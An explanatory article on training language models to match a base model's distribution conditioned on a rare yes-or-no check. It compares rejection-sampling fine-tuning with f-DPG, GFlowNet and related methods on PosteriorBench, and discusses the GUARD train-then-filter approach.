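CTL was designed for sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly replaces unpromising ones with copies of promising ones. PosteriorBench requires the probability of each response, which is hard to compute after such copying. Xun and colleagues therefore tested CTL without the copying step, so their results don't measure the full method.

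### Ordinary fine-tuning usually wins

The next table gives averages over the 21 tasks, with three runs per task, at about 500,000 inferences per run.

| Method | Runs below the 10% threshold (of 63) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Median pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 0 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 24% |
| GFlowNet | 10 | 13.5 | 20.5 | 91% |
| CTL | 6 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 44% |
| GDC | 2 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 29% |
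| KL-DPG | 19 | 36.4 | 68.1 | 21% |

JS-DPG did no better than KL-DPG here, although Jensen–Shannon had an advantage over forward KL in 2023. JS-DPG's median pass rate was 2.1%, so more than half of its runs missed the threshold. On a subset of 12 tasks with one run each, the two methods had nearly the same forward KL (35.6 for JS-DPG and 35.1 for KL-DPG), but JS-DPG had a higher reverse KL (75.1 against 66.2) and more failed runs (six against four).

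Results are similar at other budgets. With few inferences, every training method, including ordinary fine-tuning, mostly misses the threshold. With more, the other training methods have a higher KL in both directions than fine-tuning at the same budget, except that GFlowNet has a slightly lower reverse KL at its largest budget, by less than one standard error.

The best result is still far from the target. A forward KL of 10 means that, on a geometric average, the policy gives exact samples about 22,000 times less probability than the target does. Xun and colleagues also tried prompting the base model to show the behaviour. At smaller budgets, prompts carefully selected from many candidates gave a better fit than fine-tuning. But prompting improved little beyond about 100,000 inferences, and fine-tuning matched it after about a million.

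Results on individual tasks show where the methods differ. Each entry below gives one run's forward KL, then its reverse KL, at the method's largest budget.

| Method | Em dash in a book review (1 in 40) | Mention of ChatGPT (1 in 20,000) | Swear word (1 in 56,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 0.4 / 0.3 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 6.7 / 6.6 |
| GFlowNet | 2.0 / 1.4 | 4.8 / 1.6 | 7.8 / 2.7 |
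| CTL | 2.2 / 1.9 | 23.7 / 3.9 | 11.0 / 7.0 |
| GDC | 2.1 / 2.7 | 38.0 / 36.5 | 49.8 / 59.6 |
| KL-DPG | 6.9 / 8.2 | 48.2 / 59.1 | below threshold |
| JS-DPG | 6.8 / 6.8 | below threshold | below threshold |

CTL's result on the ChatGPT task is a real case of the problem in the example with kinds A and B. Its reverse KL of 3.9 is close to fine-tuning's, but its forward KL is nine times fine-tuning's. Its responses are plausible, but it misses much of the target.

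### Why f-DPG did badly

Rare successes explain part of the result, because a policy can't learn from successes it hasn't sampled. At about 500,000 inferences, all the failed runs of methods other than fine-tuning were on tasks with a base rate below 1 in 100, and most were on tasks with a base rate below 1 in 10,000.

But fine-tuning has the same shortage of passing responses. At a base rate of 1 in 50,000, this budget allows about 430,000 draws, of which about nine pass. Fine-tuning probably does better because it can train on those nine responses thousands of times, whereas f-DPG uses each sample for one update and then discards it. GFlowNet, which also reuses its successes, came closest to fine-tuning on forward KL.

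Reusing training responses can lead to memorization, so Xun and colleagues compared fine-tuned policies with a sampler that returns a random training response. At budgets of a million inferences or more, the fine-tuned policy had a lower KL divergence in both directions on every task, so it had done more than memorize its training set.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because both f-DPG methods also did much worse on the em-dash task, where one response in 40 passes before training. Forward KL isn't the cause either, since fine-tuning and GDC also minimize it. GDC's lead over KL-DPG suggests that training is unstable when the samples come from a constantly changing policy. Parshakova and colleagues used a frozen copy of the policy in 2019 because of this problem.

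The saved checkpoints also suggest instability. PosteriorBench lets each method submit an earlier version of its policy, chosen by a score that estimates reverse KL and tested against the threshold. In the subset of 12 tasks, 8 KL-DPG runs passed under this rule, but only one would have passed with its final policy. The other seven therefore produced the behaviour often enough at an earlier checkpoint but not at the end of training. Anyone who uses f-DPG on a rare condition should save checkpoints and test them.

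Unequal tuning may account for some of the gap. Xun and colleagues tried several learning rates and batch sizes for KL-DPG on two practice tasks and kept the original settings. They used the same settings for JS-DPG without tuning it separately. For fine-tuning, they searched a wider range, including which layers to train and how to divide the budget. This difference seems unlikely to explain a forward KL more than three times as high, but it makes the exact size of the gap uncertain.

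### An earlier result in the other direction

Kim and colleagues compared KL-DPG with rejection-sampling fine-tuning in 2024, also using exact samples. In their first task, Google's Gemma-2B had to include "amazing" in a 30-token text, which it did about once in 435 attempts. In the second, a GPT-2 model trained on short stories had to end a story with a sad opening on a very happy sentence, which it did about once in 200 attempts. In both tasks, rejection-sampling fine-tuning stopped improving, while KL-DPG kept improving and reached a lower forward KL.

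A limited number of examples is a more likely cause of the plateau than the growing difference between the policy and the base model that supplied the samples, to which Kim and colleagues partly attribute it. In the first task, a budget of 800,000 draws yields only about 1,840 passing texts. Their explanation is doubtful because passing samples from the base model are exact samples from the target, however far the policy has moved.

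Batch size may explain why KL-DPG did so much better in Kim and colleagues' experiments than in PosteriorBench. They used 2,000 to 10,000 samples per update, and a batch of 10,000 contains about 23 passing texts at the start of the "amazing" task. The 2023 paper, whose settings Xun and colleagues started from, lists 258 samples for its word tasks. Kim and colleagues also used a single learning rate for both methods, so their fine-tuning baseline may have been weaker than the tuned one in PosteriorBench.

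No experiment has varied these factors separately. PosteriorBench is the stronger evidence about very rare conditions because it has 21 tasks and a tuned baseline. The 2024 results show that f-DPG can beat fine-tuning on moderately rare conditions when its batches are large.

### Training first, then filtering

Kim and colleagues did the comparison to find the best first stage for their method, GUARD. GUARD trains a policy towards the filtered target, then samples from the policy at generation time until a response passes the check. Every output therefore passes, which training alone can't guarantee.

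The outputs follow π_V. With V as the policy's pass rate, the identity from the 2023 comparison splits the forward KL into two parts:

KL(p||π) = KL(p||π_V) + log(1/V)

The first part is the distortion that remains after filtering. The second determines the average number of draws per output, which is 1/V. Neither part can be negative, so a low forward KL guarantees both a good fit and few draws per output. If the forward KL is 1.5, for example, an output takes at most e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 draws on average.

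To avoid the slow start, Kim and colleagues first prompt the base model with an instruction such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'". They fine-tune the policy on the responses that satisfy the constraint, then continue with KL-DPG. The final target is still the base model's distribution without the instruction, so KL-DPG can correct the bias the prompt introduced.

On the "amazing" task, the pass rate rose from 0.23% to 41.6%, which cut the average number of draws per passing text from 435 to about 2.4. On the story task, the pass rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, which cut the average from 200 draws to about 3.3. After filtering, the forward KL on the "amazing" task was 0.63. A crude alternative, which adds "amazing" as the last token if the word hasn't appeared yet, also passes every time but has a forward KL of 6.06.

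Prompting and filtering without training gave a high pass rate but a poor fit. The word "amazing" clustered near the beginning of the texts, whereas in exact samples it was spread fairly evenly. The texts also resembled each other more, with a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.156, compared with 0.032 for exact samples and 0.040 for the trained and filtered policy.

Filtering removes failures but can't restore missing responses. The policy that almost never produces kind B already passes every time, so a filter would leave it unchanged. A stricter acceptance rule can correct some of the distortion by accepting each passing response with probability

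min(1, p(x)/(cπ(x)))

This rule rejects some of the responses that the policy overproduces, and a larger constant c brings the output closer to the target. Kim and colleagues tried it on a policy with a forward KL of about 2 after filtering. They measured the improvement by comparing where in the text "amazing" appeared. Halving this rough measure of divergence took 1.36 times as many draws, and reducing it to a tenth took almost ten times as many.

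### Which method to use

Training is worthwhile only if the base model rarely passes and many outputs are needed. On the "amazing" task, training used about 800,000 samples and then saved about 433 draws per text, so it reduces the total number of samples only after roughly 1,850 texts, even if we ignore the compute used for the gradient steps. Below that number, filtering the base model's output takes less compute and gives exact samples.

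When a developer needs a larger number of outputs from one prompt and has a yes-or-no check, rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the best first choice. Training needs no importance weights or estimate of Z, and the developer can set aside some of the passing responses as test samples. If the fit is still poor, the developer could continue training the fine-tuned policy using f-DPG with large batches. Kim and colleagues used a similar warm start, but Xun and colleagues started f-DPG only from the base model, so PosteriorBench doesn't measure how well the combination works on very rare conditions.

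If the check can be run at generation time, filtering the trained policy's output makes sense with either kind of training. Otherwise, the policy's own pass rate matters much more, and the 10% that PosteriorBench requires would be far too low for most uses.

The case for f-DPG is stronger with graded rewards, because every response carries some information and training doesn't have to wait for a first success. The base model's samples also need weights or a further rejection step before they represent the target. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with classifier scores, KL-DPG reached forward KLs of 1.12 for toxic stories and 0.57 for negative reviews. With the same number of training samples on the toxicity task, it fit the target better when the samples were exact, reaching a forward KL of 1.50, than when it had to approximate them by weighting, which gave 2.48. Finding the exact samples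 took much longer, however.

PosteriorBench also doesn't test training one policy on many prompts, because it trains a separate policy for each task. A model trained on thousands of prompts can apply what it learns from one to another, which might help f-DPG find passing responses to hard prompts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would need passing responses for enough of the prompts, and weights to keep the easy prompts from dominating training.

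Longer responses are difficult for fine-tuning too. Xun and colleagues tried it on two behaviours that a language model has to judge, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Only late checkpoints passed the 10% threshold, and by then the policy had overfitted its training responses. When they lowered the threshold to 1%, earlier checkpoints qualified, and fine-tuning then had the lowest KL in both directions on one behaviour, false claims to have a physical body.
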